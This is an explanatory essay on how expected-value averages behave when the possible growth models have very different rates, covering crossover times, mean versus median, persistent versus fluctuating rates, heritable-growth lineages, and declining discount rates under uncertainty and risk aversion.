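# Expected-value reasoning across growth models with very different rates

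## Growth rates, growth models and averages over uncertain outcomes

Expected-value reasoning is a way to forecast or choose under uncertainty by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Economists and philosophers often apply it to things that grow, such as world output, an investment or the population of the far future, without knowing how fast the growth will be or what rule it follows. This can be awkward, because a very unlikely outcome can make up most of the average. Suppose a forecaster is 99% confident that an economy will double over the next few decades and assigns the remaining 1% to a ten-thousandfold rise. Her average forecast is an economy about 102 times its present size, and 98% of that figure comes from the 1% chance of a ten-thousandfold rise.

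People disagree about whether such a number should move a decision. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, almost regardless of the other 99%, unless an equally extreme possibility offsets it. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, is more uneasy. He finds that the case for longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the far future, is robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value. But on some reasonable views of the facts, the case rests on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and he calls a willingness to act on those "Pascalian fanaticism".

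Real forecasts can differ by as much as the invented ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published views of AI's effect on the economy with the historical trend of 2.07% annual growth in world output. At the low end, estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu come to about 0.12% a year for a decade. At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the 2020s.

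### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity A is its rate of change divided by its current size, or (dA/dt)/A. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 3% a year is 3.05% larger after one year, because each addition starts to grow immediately. This difference is trivial at 3%, but a continuous rate of 30% makes the quantity 35% larger after one year.

Doubling time is often easier to picture than a growth rate. For a constant continuous rate, it equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the rate. A quantity doubles in about 69 years at 1% a year, 23 years at 3%, and 2.3 years at 30%. The forecaster's ten-thousandfold rise takes a little over thirteen doublings, or about 31 years at 30% and 307 years at 3%.

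The formula can also be used to calculate a growth rate from a doubling time. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that gross world product, the combined output of all countries, doubled between 2000 and 2019. A doubling in 19 years implies an average growth rate of about 3.6% a year.

Modest differences in growth rates compound over time. In the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists forecast US growth with and without a scenario of rapid AI progress. If the US economy grew 3.5% a year in the rapid scenario rather than 2.5%, it would be 25% larger in 2050.

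### Classes of growth

A growth model is a rule that says how a quantity changes over time. One equation covers several of the common ones, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant that scales the rate of increase, and the exponent r determines how strongly that rate depends on the quantity's current size.

With r = 0 there is no feedback. The quantity gains the same amount every year, and growth is linear.

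When r is between 0 and 1, the feedback is partial and growth is polynomial, meaning that the quantity rises as a power of time. Growth is quadratic when r is one half and cubic when r is two thirds. Tarsney uses a cubic model for a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed, since the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. A quantity that grows as t³ has a growth rate of 3/t, which is 30% in year 10, 3% in year 100 and 0.3% in year 1,000. It keeps growing forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

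Exponential growth is the case r = 1. The increase is proportional to the size, so the growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. Money at a fixed rate of compound interest grows this way.

Logistic growth begins like exponential growth and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where A is the quantity and K is the ceiling. The relative growth rate is 90% of k when A is a tenth of K, half of k when A is half of K, and close to zero near the ceiling. Ord points out that the early part of many S-shaped curves looks almost exactly exponential, because the term that slows growth starts very small.

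Hyperbolic growth is what the equation gives when r is greater than 1. It is convenient to write the exponent as 1 + ε and the constant as c:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

The growth rate is now cA^ε, which rises as the quantity rises. With ε = 1, a quantity twice as large grows at twice the rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from a growth rate of 3%, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the one after that 4.2. The total time never exceeds 33.3 years, however many doublings there are, and the quantity goes to infinity as that date approaches. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. In general, it occurs after 1/(ε × starting growth rate) years.

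Hyperbolic growth can follow from ordinary economic assumptions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) derives it for an economy in which output can pay for more of every input and in which doubling all the inputs more than doubles output.

Researchers can use the model without believing in the infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in it; researchers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, and treat the singularity as a sign that something new must have taken over by that point. The curve may still fit well for a while before it fails.

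The table follows an index that starts at 1 with a growth rate of 3% under each of these rules.

| Growth model | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years | Growth rate in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.30 | 1.90 | 4.0 | 1.6% |
| Cubic | 1.33 | 2.20 | 8.0 | 2.3% |
| Logistic, ceiling at 10 | 1.34 | 2.32 | 7.6 | 2.6% |
| Exponential | 1.35 | 2.46 | 20.1 | 3.0% |
| Hyperbolic, ε = 1 | 1.43 | 10.0 | no value (infinite at 33.3 years) | 30% |

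After ten years, the top and bottom rows differ by only a tenth, but after thirty years the hyperbolic index is about four times the exponential one.

Ord shows that a growth rate can keep rising without the growth being hyperbolic. If a quantity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it outgrows every exponential curve but still has a finite value at every date. Ord studies AI systems that help to build their successors, where progress comes in rounds. If there is a minimum time for a round, no singularity can occur, however large the gain from each round.

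### Credences, mixtures and two kinds of average

A growth hypothesis is a growth model with its parameters fixed. For example, "output grows exponentially" is a model, and "output grows exponentially at 3% a year" is a hypothesis. The fast hypothesis is the one with the highest growth rate among those a person is considering.

A credence is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis, given the evidence. For instance, economists in the survey mentioned above gave an average probability of 14% that the rapid AI progress scenario would best match the world in 2030. That figure describes their opinion rather than a counted frequency, and it can be badly founded. Tarsney therefore distinguishes people's actual credences, which may be irrational, from the probabilities their evidence supports, and he holds that only the latter bear on what they ought to do.

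A mixture is a probability distribution that combines the predictions of several hypotheses, each weighted by a person's credence in that hypothesis. For example, a person might have 20% credence that an index grows at 1% a year, 79% that it grows at 3%, and 1% that it grows at 30%. Their mixture for the index's size at any future date then consists of three possible sizes with those probabilities.

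The mean and the median are two ways to summarize a mixture as a single number. The mean, or expected value, is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the forecaster at the start, it is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 102. She gives no probability to anything near 102, because she thinks the economy will either double or grow ten-thousandfold. The median is the outcome at the midpoint of the probability distribution, which for her is 2. If she decides that the unlikely boom would instead multiply the economy by a million, her mean jumps to about 10,002 and her median stays at 2. Both are valid summaries, but the mean depends on how large the extreme outcome is, while the median depends only on which side of the middle that outcome falls.

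A distribution's tail, the region of rare and very large outcomes, determines how much its mean depends on extremes. The bell-shaped normal distribution, which fits adult heights quite well, has a thin tail. The chance of an outcome more than two standard deviations above the average is about 2%. For more than four standard deviations, the chance is about one in 30,000, and for more than eight, it is less than one in a quadrillion. Such extreme outcomes are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the mean.

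A fat tail thins out much more slowly, roughly as a power of the outcome's size. If the power is 2, doubling the outcome's size cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter, however large the outcome already is. Rare outcomes can then contribute much of the mean, and if the tail is fat enough, the mean has no finite value.

### Chance, parameters and models

Uncertainty about future growth comes from different places, and a single forecast can contain all of them.

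Some of the uncertainty is chance variation within a model. Wars, epidemics and lucky inventions push growth above or below its usual path even when the model's rule and parameters are known exactly. Roodman builds this variation into a hyperbolic model of world output by adding a random shock at every instant. He imagines alternative histories in which an epidemic or a change in climate delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and finds that such possibilities typically fatten the upper tail of the forecast.

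Parameter uncertainty is different, because an error in a parameter does not average out. Consider an index that starts at 1 and is expected to grow 3% a year for a century. If growth strays from that rate by about 2 percentage points each year, independently, good and bad years largely cancel, and the index typically ends between 16 and 25. If growth is instead perfectly steady but nobody knows whether the rate is 1% or 5%, the index ends at 2.7 or 148. The yearly uncertainty is the same size in both cases, but in the second the same error recurs every year and compounds for the whole century.

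Parameters estimated from data carry this sort of uncertainty even when the fit is good. Roodman's preferred estimate of ε, from output figures going back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. With that value, the hyperbolic equation without shocks reaches a singularity about 61 years after starting at 3% growth. Raising ε by two standard errors shortens the time to 51 years, and lowering it by two lengthens the time to 74.

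Finally, the model itself may be wrong. Tarsney, for example, uses one model in which humanity settles other star systems and the potential value of civilisation grows as the cube of time, and another in which humanity stays on Earth and growth ends. A better estimate of the speed of settlement would make the first model more precise, but it would not show which model is right.

This is also why a probability calculated inside a model can mislead when it stands alone. Roodman's preferred estimate puts the chance that world output never explodes at about 10⁻⁶⁹, but this figure assumes that the model is right. He does not take the result literally, since infinite output would break the laws of physics. Chappell repeats a warning from Toby Ord and colleagues that the chance of a flaw in the argument behind a tiny probability may be far larger than the probability itself. Someone who gives Roodman's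 model a 1% chance of being right gets a probability of about 1% for an explosion from it, and would get practically the same if the model put the chance of no explosion at one in a thousand.

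## Why the fastest growth model comes to dominate an average

A hypothesis with 1% credence barely affects an average at first, but over a few decades it can come to account for nearly all of it. For example, a forecaster with the credences introduced earlier assigns 20% to growth of 1% a year, 79% to 3% and 1% to 30%. Her index starts at 1, and each rate is continuous and constant.

After ten years, the index will stand at 1.11, 1.35 or 20.1. Weighted by their credences, these outcomes contribute 0.22, 1.07 and 0.20 to the mean, which comes to 1.49. The fast hypothesis supplies 13.5% of it. The same sum for other dates gives this table:

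| Year | From the 1% hypothesis | From the 3% hypothesis | From the 30% hypothesis | Mean | Median | Fast share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.07 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.35 | 13.5% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 4.03 | 5.72 | 1.82 | 71% |
| 30 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 2.46 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.33 | 3.54 | 32,690 | 32,694 | 4.48 | 99.99% |

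The forecaster's credence in the fast hypothesis is 1% in every row. Her mean for year 20 is 5.7, yet she is 99% confident that the index will be below 2 that year. If she dropped the fast hypothesis and scaled up the other two credences to sum to 100%, her mean for year 30 would fall from 83 to 2.2.

The median is always the 3% outcome, because the lowest outcome has the first 20% of the probability and the 3% outcome has the next 79%.

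### The crossover time

The crossover time is the date from which the fast hypothesis contributes more to the mean than a slower, likelier one. It comes from setting the two contributions equal:

p_fast × e^(g_fast × t) = p_slow × e^(g_slow × t)

Here p is a credence and g a growth rate. Dividing both sides by p_fast × e^(g_slow × t) and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(p_slow / p_fast) / (g_fast − g_slow)

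The 30% hypothesis overtakes the 3% hypothesis in its contribution to the average after ln(79)/0.27, or 16.2 years. The 3% hypothesis is likelier, and its contribution starts out 79 times as large. The 30% hypothesis grows faster by a continuous rate of 27% a year, so its relative contribution doubles every 2.6 years, and it takes a little over six doublings to make up the factor of 79. It overtakes the 1% hypothesis sooner, after 10.3 years, and contributes more than the other two combined from year 16.8.

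The crossover time depends on the logarithm of the credence, so even a drastic cut in credence delays the crossover only a little. If the forecaster lowers the credence in the fast hypothesis from 1% to 0.1%, the crossover comes later by ln(10)/0.27, or 8.5 years. Each further tenfold cut delays it by another 8.5 years. At a credence of one in a million the crossover comes after about 50 years, and at one in a billion after about 76.

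Cutting the credence in the fast hypothesis from 1% to 0.1% lowers its share of the mean in year 20 from 71% to 19%, so the difference is worth arguing about for a decision whose effects end that year. By year 30, the fast hypothesis supplies more than three quarters of the mean even at 0.1% credence.

Halving the gap between the growth rates doubles the crossover time. A 1% credence in 10% growth would need 62 years to overtake the 3% hypothesis, and each tenfold cut in credence would add 33 years. When the rates are close together, the credences determine which hypothesis dominates the average over any ordinary planning period. With 1% credence in 3.5% growth and the rest in 2.5%, the crossover would come after about 460 years.

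### How fast the mean grows

The mean has a growth rate of its own. Differentiating the sum of the contributions and dividing by the sum gives

growth rate of the mean = Σ p g e^(gt) / Σ p e^(gt)

The mean's growth rate is an average of the three hypotheses' growth rates, weighted by each hypothesis's share of the mean. At the start those shares equal the credences, and the mean grows at 2.9% a year. Its growth rate rises with the fast hypothesis's share, reaching 6.3% in year 10, 22% in year 20 and 29.3% in year 30. It approaches 30% but never reaches it.

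The speed of this rise equals the variance of the growth rates, again weighted by shares of the mean. The variance is small when one hypothesis accounts for most of the mean and largest when the fast and slow hypotheses account for about half each. In the example, the growth rate of the mean rises by 0.08 percentage points a year at the start, by 1.9 points a year around year 17, and hardly at all after year 40.

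Averaging would make a plot of the mean look like accelerating growth, even though growth is steady under every hypothesis in the mixture. The forecaster gives no probability to growth speeding up from 3% to 22% over twenty years, so it would be a mistake to read the curve as a forecast of that path.

The growth rate of an expected value is different from the expected value of a growth rate. For the forecaster in year 20, the first is 22% and the second is 2.9%. Peters and Adamou (2018) mention in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* that they dropped their earlier notation for the first quantity because it caused confusion on a closely related point.

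### Averaging levels, rates and logarithms

The average so far has been of levels, meaning the sizes the index might reach, so it gives the expected size of the index. This is the relevant average when the payoff is proportional to that size. For example, a contract that pays one dollar per index point in year 20 has an expected payout of $5.72.

The forecaster could instead average the growth rates. With her credences, the expected growth rate is 0.20 × 1% + 0.79 × 3% + 0.01 × 30%, or 2.87%. Compounding that rate for thirty years gives an index of 2.4, but the expected size is 83. Averaging growth forecasts before compounding leaves out nearly everything that the fast hypothesis contributes to the expected size.

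The remaining option is to average the logarithm of the index, which amounts to counting doublings. Under the three hypotheses, the index doubles 0.29, 0.87 and 8.7 times by year 20. The weighted average is 0.83 doublings, which corresponds to an index of 1.78. This average suits someone who values every doubling equally, whether from 1 to 2 or from 200 to 400, and who is therefore risk-averse about the level of the index.

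In the average of logarithms, the fast hypothesis supplies 10.5% of the total at every date because its logarithm stays ten times that of the 3% hypothesis.

Averaging rates and averaging logarithms give the same result here only because each rate is constant, so the logarithm of the index is the rate multiplied by the time. With hyperbolic growth, the rate changes over time and the two results differ. The hyperbolic index in the earlier table reaches 30% growth in year 30, but its average growth rate over the thirty years is 7.7%. A forecaster who included that model would have to say whether she was averaging growth rates in year 30 or growth up to year 30.

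### A rate that stays fixed and a rate that changes every year

The fast hypothesis comes to dominate the mean because its rate persists. Suppose instead that chance picks a new rate for the index every year, with the same probabilities of 20%, 79% and 1%. Each year then multiplies the mean by 0.20 × e^0.01 + 0.79 × e^0.03 + 0.01 × e^0.3, or 1.0296. Over thirty years the mean grows by a factor of 2.4, compared with 83 when the rate persists. A single year at 30% adds little to the mean, and the probability of thirty in a row is 10⁻⁶⁰.

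A neater comparison uses a normally distributed growth rate with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1%. If the logarithm of an outcome is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the expected outcome is exp(m + v/2). The comparison therefore depends on the variance of the logarithm after a century.

If the growth rate is fixed but unknown, a century multiplies its mean of 0.02 and its standard deviation of 0.01 by 100. The logarithm of the index then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the expected index is exp(2 + 0.5), or 12.2. If the rate changes independently every year, the logarithm has the same mean, but a hundred yearly variances of 0.0001 add up to only 0.01, so the expected index is exp(2 + 0.005), or 7.43. The median is exp(2), or 7.39, in both cases.

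The difference widens with time because the variance grows with the square of the horizon when the rate is fixed, but only in proportion to the horizon when the rate changes yearly. With yearly changes, the mean grows at 2.005% forever. With a fixed unknown rate, the mean is growing at 3% by year 100 and 4% by year 200, and its growth rate keeps rising because a normal distribution has no highest rate.

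Most uncertainty about growth probably lies between these two cases. If the growth rate changes every ten years, the expected index after a century is exp(2.05), or 7.8. If it changes every fifty years, the expected index is exp(2.25), or 9.5.

Economists' uncertainty about long-run growth appears to be mostly about the persistent growth rate rather than yearly shocks. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) gives a median forecast of 2.1% a year for growth in world output per head between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Independent yearly shocks could produce that much spread in a ninety-year average only if growth swung by about 10 percentage points from year to year, which is far more than it does. If the distribution is roughly normal, median output per head in 2100 is 6.6 times its 2010 level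 and the mean is 10.8 times.

The contrast also appears in models of AI progress. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models an intelligence explosion, in which AI research feeds on its own results. It finds that uncertainty about a fixed parameter makes the expected wait infinite, while the model's intrinsic randomness alone would not.

Short-lived shocks can still separate the mean from the median if they are large. Peters and Adamou study geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which a quantity grows at a steady underlying rate μ while random shocks, whose size is measured by σ, hit it continuously. The mean grows as exp(μt) and the median as exp[(μ − σ²/2)t]. In their numerical example, μ is 0.05 and σ² is 0.2. If these are annual figures, the mean grows at 5% a year while the median shrinks at 5%. After fifty years, the mean is 12 times the starting value and the median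 is 8% of it.

Simulated animal populations behave in much the same way. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) simulates populations whose conditions are randomly good or bad in each generation. In one set of runs, the population multiplied by 1.29 in good generations and by less in bad ones, for an average factor of 1.005. When good and bad generations are equally common, the bad factor has to be 0.72, and a typical population shrinks by about 3.6% a generation. When more than half of the generations were good, the bad ones had to be harsher still to keep the same average, and almost every population died out. The mean population size still grew because of a few exceptional runs.

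### Lineages with different growth rates

An average over growth rates can also describe a population whose members actually grow at different rates. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) studies a population in which each newborn inherits its parent's birth rate and keeps it until a new one is drawn at random. Heller and Robson call this heritable risk.

In a simplified version, everyone draws a new birth rate at the same moment, every τ years, independently of everyone else. If a share q of the population draws the rate r, the population's long-run growth rate is

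(1/τ) × ln Σ q e^(rτ)

The expression inside the logarithm is the mean of a mixture, calculated the same way as for the index. With the three rates in the running example, the population would grow 2.9% a year if its members drew new rates every year, and 8.7% a year if they drew them every twenty years. As the interval between draws lengthens, growth approaches 30% a year.

In the full model, each individual draws a new rate at random moments, at an average frequency of λ per year. Growth x then solves the equation

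x = λ Σ q r / (λ + x − r)

Heller and Robson prove that the population's growth rate, x, is always above the average birth rate. They also prove that x is never more than λ, the rate at which individuals draw new birth rates, below the highest birth rate, however rare that rate is. In their example, each draw has a 10% chance of giving a birth rate of 5% and a 90% chance of giving zero, so the average is 0.5%. There are no deaths. If individuals draw a new rate once a century on average, the population grows at 4.1% a year, and 82% of its members have the high rate. If they draw once a decade, it grows at 0.85% a year.

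Individuals with a high birth rate have more offspring, and those offspring have the same high rate, so fast lineages make up a growing share of the population. Drawing new rates works against this by moving members of fast lineages back to slower rates. The same correction applies to a growth hypothesis. If the 30% hypothesis included a 5% chance each year that rapid growth would end, its contribution from scenarios where rapid growth continued would rise at 25% a year, and the crossover with the 3% hypothesis would come by about year 20 instead of year 16.

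Demographers disagree about how strongly this mechanism affects human populations. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) modifies the United Nations population model, in which fertility eventually hovers around a long-run average, by replacing that average with partly inherited fertility. The modified model assumes that genes account for 30% of the variation in family size. Its median projection for the end of the century is 2.21 children per woman, compared with 1.82 in the original model. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 rather than 11.3 billion.

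Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, reply that inheritance does not guarantee growth. If the average woman in a high-fertility group has 1.2 daughters and 80% of them remain in the group, each woman is replaced by only 0.96 high-fertility daughters on average. The total population still declines when they add a low-fertility group whose women have 0.33 daughters on average, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. They also point out that fertility within high-fertility groups fell from one generation of women to the next in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined.

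Other evidence suggests that the inheritance of family size is real but weak in modern populations. According to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, each additional sibling is associated with about 4% more children. Vogl finds that large families push average fertility up as it nears replacement level, though Arenberg and colleagues describe the historical effect as small. The fastest-growing lineages come to dominate only if their growth rate stays high and most of their descendants keep it, and neither condition holds reliably for human fertility.

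### Why lineages differ from rival hypotheses

The formula for the mean of a population of lineages also gives the mean over rival hypotheses, but only the population mean describes something that exists. In a large population whose lineages grow at 1%, 3% and 30%, a census in year 20 would count about 5.7 people for each one at the start, and 71% of them would belong to the fast lineages. If the three rates are instead rival hypotheses about a single index, the index in year 20 will be 1.2, 1.8 or 403, and nobody will observe the mean of 5.7. That mean matters only to someone who has a reason to choose by expected value.

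Heller and Robson draw a similar distinction in terms of correlation. Vertical correlation, between parents and offspring, raises a population's growth because success compounds, while horizontal correlation, between members of the same generation, lowers it because they all have bad luck together. An unknown growth rate for the world economy is fully correlated in both ways, because it persists over time and applies to everyone.

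Even with actual lineages, the total follows the mean only if there are enough of them. Heller and Robson describe a dynasty that either quadruples or dies out in each period, with equal probability. Its expected size doubles every period, so if a thousand dynasties start with one member each, their expected total after twenty periods is about a billion. But the chance that even one of them survives that long is about 0.1%. With more periods, the expected total grows without limit, while the probability that all the dynasties have died out approaches 1.

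Migration can keep a few groups from dominating a population. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 people in 300 dynasties, each with a shared birth rate. With very little movement between dynasties, a couple of them came to hold most of the population. The population grew at first, but began to shrink after a couple of thousand years and died out. When people moved more often, successful dynasties spread their offspring among many others, and growth stayed close to the positive rate the theory predicts.

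Peters and Adamou calculate how long an average over a limited number of cases can keep up with the expected value. For N independent quantities under geometric Brownian motion, the largest one begins to dominate the average after about 2 ln(N)/σ² years, and the average then starts to fall behind. With 256 quantities and their value of σ², this takes about 55 years. The formula gives zero years for a single quantity, which is the forecaster's case because she has three hypotheses but only one index.

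## How discounting and risk aversion change which model dominates

The fast-growth hypothesis dominates the mean because the mean averages future sizes. Someone deciding whether to pay now for a distant benefit has to compare present values instead, and the slowest-growth hypothesis can dominate an average of present values.

Economists turn a future payoff into a present value by discounting it, which is compound interest in reverse. At a constant interest rate r, the discount factor e^(−rt) is the value today of a dollar due in t years. A million dollars due in 200 years is worth about $135,000 today at 1%, $335 at 4% and 83 cents at 7%. Nobody knows the rate needed to weigh the cost of cutting carbon emissions against damage two centuries away.

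### Averaging present values

A planner who does not know the rate should average discount factors rather than rates, argues Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. Suppose that rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely, and that whichever is true will hold for all 200 years. The average rate is 4%. But the average present value of the million dollars is about $67,700, roughly 200 times what a 4% rate would give. The single rate that produces this value is the effective rate,

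R(t) = −(1/t) × ln Σ p e^(−rt)

which comes to 1.35%.

The 7% scenario has almost no effect on the average because it makes the payoff almost worthless today. Its probability remains one half, but its share of the average present value is 4.7% for a payoff in year 50, 0.25% in year 100 and about six in a million in year 200. By year 200, delaying the payoff another year reduces its present value by only 1%. The effective rate for the whole period is slightly higher because it includes the early decades, when the 7% scenario still affected the average.

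Weitzman proves that the discount rate between two dates in the very distant future approaches the lowest rate in the mixture, however small its probability. When each scenario has a constant rate, the year-to-year discount rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the scenarios' rates, with each scenario weighted by its share of present value. This is the earlier formula for the growth rate of the mean with its sign reversed.

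Like the dominance of the fast hypothesis, this result depends on persistence. Weitzman imagines one future in which a technology nobody has yet conceived brings enormous progress, and another in which people feel crowded, polluted and disappointed by slow productivity growth. Either future could last. Even if interest rates fluctuate around a long-run average, people can only estimate that average, and any error in the estimate persists. Weitzman also assumes that the project is small relative to the world economy and that its payoff is uncorrelated with how the economy turns out.

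### Averaging future values

An equally natural calculation gives the opposite conclusion. In *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, Gollier (2003) considers a project that returns 1% a year for certain, when the capital market will return either 0% or 5% a year with equal probability. After 200 years, a dollar in the project becomes about $7. A dollar in the market becomes either $1 or about $17,000, which averages over a thousand times the project's payoff. A risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the expected amount, would choose the market.

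Here the planner averages compound growth factors, and the effective rate is

R(t) = (1/t) × ln Σ p e^(rt)

If the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, compounded continuously, a dollar invested for 200 years grows to either $7.39 or $1.2 million. The average is about $601,000, equivalent to growth of 6.65% a year. Discounting by that average makes a certain million dollars in 200 years worth only $1.66 today, while averaging its present values at the two rates makes it worth $67,700.

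| Horizon in years | Effective rate, averaging present values | Effective rate, averaging future values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56% | 4.44% |
| 50 | 2.29% | 5.71% |
| 100 | 1.69% | 6.31% |
| 200 | 1.35% | 6.65% |
| 500 | 1.14% | 6.86% |

Economists call this the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle. Gollier thought both rules were wrong because neither starts from anyone's preferences. He traced the disagreement to who bears the risk. Future people bear it if we average future values, because the present generation in effect invests a fixed sum and leaves them whatever it becomes. The present generation bears it if we average present values, because it in effect guarantees a fixed payoff and sets aside however much that requires once it learns the rate.

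### Weighting probabilities by marginal utility

Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolve the puzzle by specifying that the planner maximises the expected utility of consumption over time. The planner must accept or reject a small project with a known payoff before knowing the return on capital. Immediately afterwards the return becomes known and stays fixed forever, and people choose their best consumption plan for that return.

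The argument relies on marginal utility, the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. Under the best plan, people are indifferent between consuming one more unit now and investing it to consume e^(rt) more units in year t:

marginal utility now = e^(rt) × marginal utility in year t

The project is worth doing if its benefit, multiplied by expected marginal utility in year t, is at least its cost multiplied by expected marginal utility now. Using the indifference condition to convert everything into present consumption gives Weitzman's formula, but with each probability weighted by marginal utility now. Converting everything into year-t consumption gives Gollier's formula, with each probability weighted by marginal utility in year t. With these weights, the two formulas yield the same rate, which falls over time towards the lowest possible rate.

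The calculation is easiest with logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. People then consume the same share of their wealth now whatever the interest rate, so their marginal utility now is the same in both scenarios. The weights therefore stay at one half each, and averaging present values gives exactly the right answer, 1.35%.

Averaging future values now gives the same answer. After 200 years, consumption is about 163,000 times higher in the 7% scenario than in the 1% scenario, so an extra dollar there is worth a 163,000th as much. Adjusting for marginal utility cuts the 7% scenario's weight from one half to about six in a million. Its $1.2 million then contributes $7.39 to the average, the same as the 1% scenario. The total of $14.78 corresponds to 1.35% a year.

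The assumption that the return never changes is essential. In *Should we discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate?*, Gollier (2009) finds that the efficient discount rate is the same at every horizon if the return on capital varies independently from one period to the next.

### Disagreement about the resolution

Traeger (2012) objects in *What's the rate?* that the resolution does not address the core of the puzzle, because weights that change with the horizon can justify almost any discounting formula. He argues that the falling and rising rates describe different kinds of uncertainty and can both be correct.

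When future economic growth is uncertain, a certain payoff becomes more valuable because it might reach people who are still poor. This lowers the discount rate. When a project's own return is uncertain, its expected payoff rises because the high return compounds. For example, if a public project will return either 1% or 7% a year for 200 years, independently of economic growth, a certain project would need to return 6.65% a year to match its expected payoff. The right rate for this comparison therefore rises with the time horizon. Traeger notes that both kinds of uncertainty make distant payoffs more attractive. The advantage from uncertainty about the project's return disappears only when that return moves exactly with the market's, so that the project pays most when people need the money least.

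If fast growth multiplies a project's payoff without making the beneficiaries richer, the fast-growth scenario can still dominate the project's expected value. If it also makes them richer, each unit of the payoff is worth less to them, and whether the scenario dominates depends on how quickly marginal utility falls.

In *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, Gollier (2014) has since criticised averaging present values on other grounds. He argues that no social preference within the standard expected-utility framework supports this method in general, because the method ignores the correlation between interest rates and future consumption. "Gamma discounting" is the version that assumes a particular probability distribution for the rates. Gollier finds that when growth rates persist, the efficient rate still falls with the horizon, and gamma discounting gives rates that are too high.

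A practical objection is that nobody knows the distribution of possible rates well enough. Freeman and Groom (2013), in *How certain are we about the certainty-equivalent long term social discount rate?*, report that government guidelines in the UK and France already used declining rates. They calculate that if experts agree on the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the rates, the social cost of carbon (the damage from one more ton of emissions) could still lie anywhere between $13.6 and $46.1. If the experts agree only on the mean, the range is $5 to $190. The ranges are wide because long-horizon present values are very sensitive to the shape of the distribution, including how much probability lies near its lower end.

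### Constant relative risk aversion and the Ramsey rule

How quickly marginal utility falls is a matter of risk aversion. Economists usually describe it with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, in which the utility of consumption c is

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η)

and marginal utility is c^(−η). The coefficient η measures aversion to proportional risks. With η = 0, every extra unit is worth the same and the person is risk-neutral. The case η = 1 is logarithmic utility. With η = 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of a further unit to a quarter.

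If consumption grows at a known rate g, this utility function leads to the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey's work of 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, meaning how much less people value well-being merely because it comes later. The term ηg accounts for later people being richer. With ρ = 0, η = 2 and growth of g = 2%, the discount rate is 4%.

Uncertain growth adds a precautionary term. If growth varies independently each year and follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ, the pricing formula that Freeman and Groom use gives

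r = ρ + ηg − ½η²σ²

The last term lowers the rate because risk-averse people save more when the future is uncertain. With σ = 1%, it reduces the rate in the example only from 4% to 3.98%. But if the growth rate is constant but unknown, with the same mean and standard deviation, this term is multiplied by the horizon. The effective rate is then 2% for a payoff in 100 years and zero for one in 200. It becomes negative at longer horizons because a normal distribution includes the possibility of arbitrarily fast decline.

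High risk aversion can make very unlikely scenarios decisive. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) assumes an unknown permanent return on capital with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 3%. With η = 3 and ρ = 0, the effective rate for a payoff in 100 years is 0.9%, so a dollar due then is worth 40 cents today. If the return were known to be 6%, that dollar would be worth a quarter of a cent.

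Returns below 1% have a probability of only about 0.5% in this model. But people who learn that the return is very low cut their consumption at once to save more. At a return of 0.4%, they consume a fifteenth of what they would at 6%, so their marginal utility is 15³, or 3,375, times as high. After weighting by marginal utility, about half of the total weight falls on returns below 1%. Weitzman calls the model a parable and accepts that a more realistic one would not give results this strong.

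### The three growth rates under risk aversion

The same method applies to the forecaster who has 20% credence in growth of 1% a year, 79% in 3% and 1% in 30%. Suppose that her index now measures a society's consumption. Under CRRA, each hypothesis contributes to expected utility in proportion to

p × e^((1−η)gt)

Risk aversion therefore multiplies every growth rate by 1 − η. The fastest hypothesis eventually dominates when η is below 1, because the multiplier is positive, but the slowest dominates when η is above 1 and the multiplier is negative.

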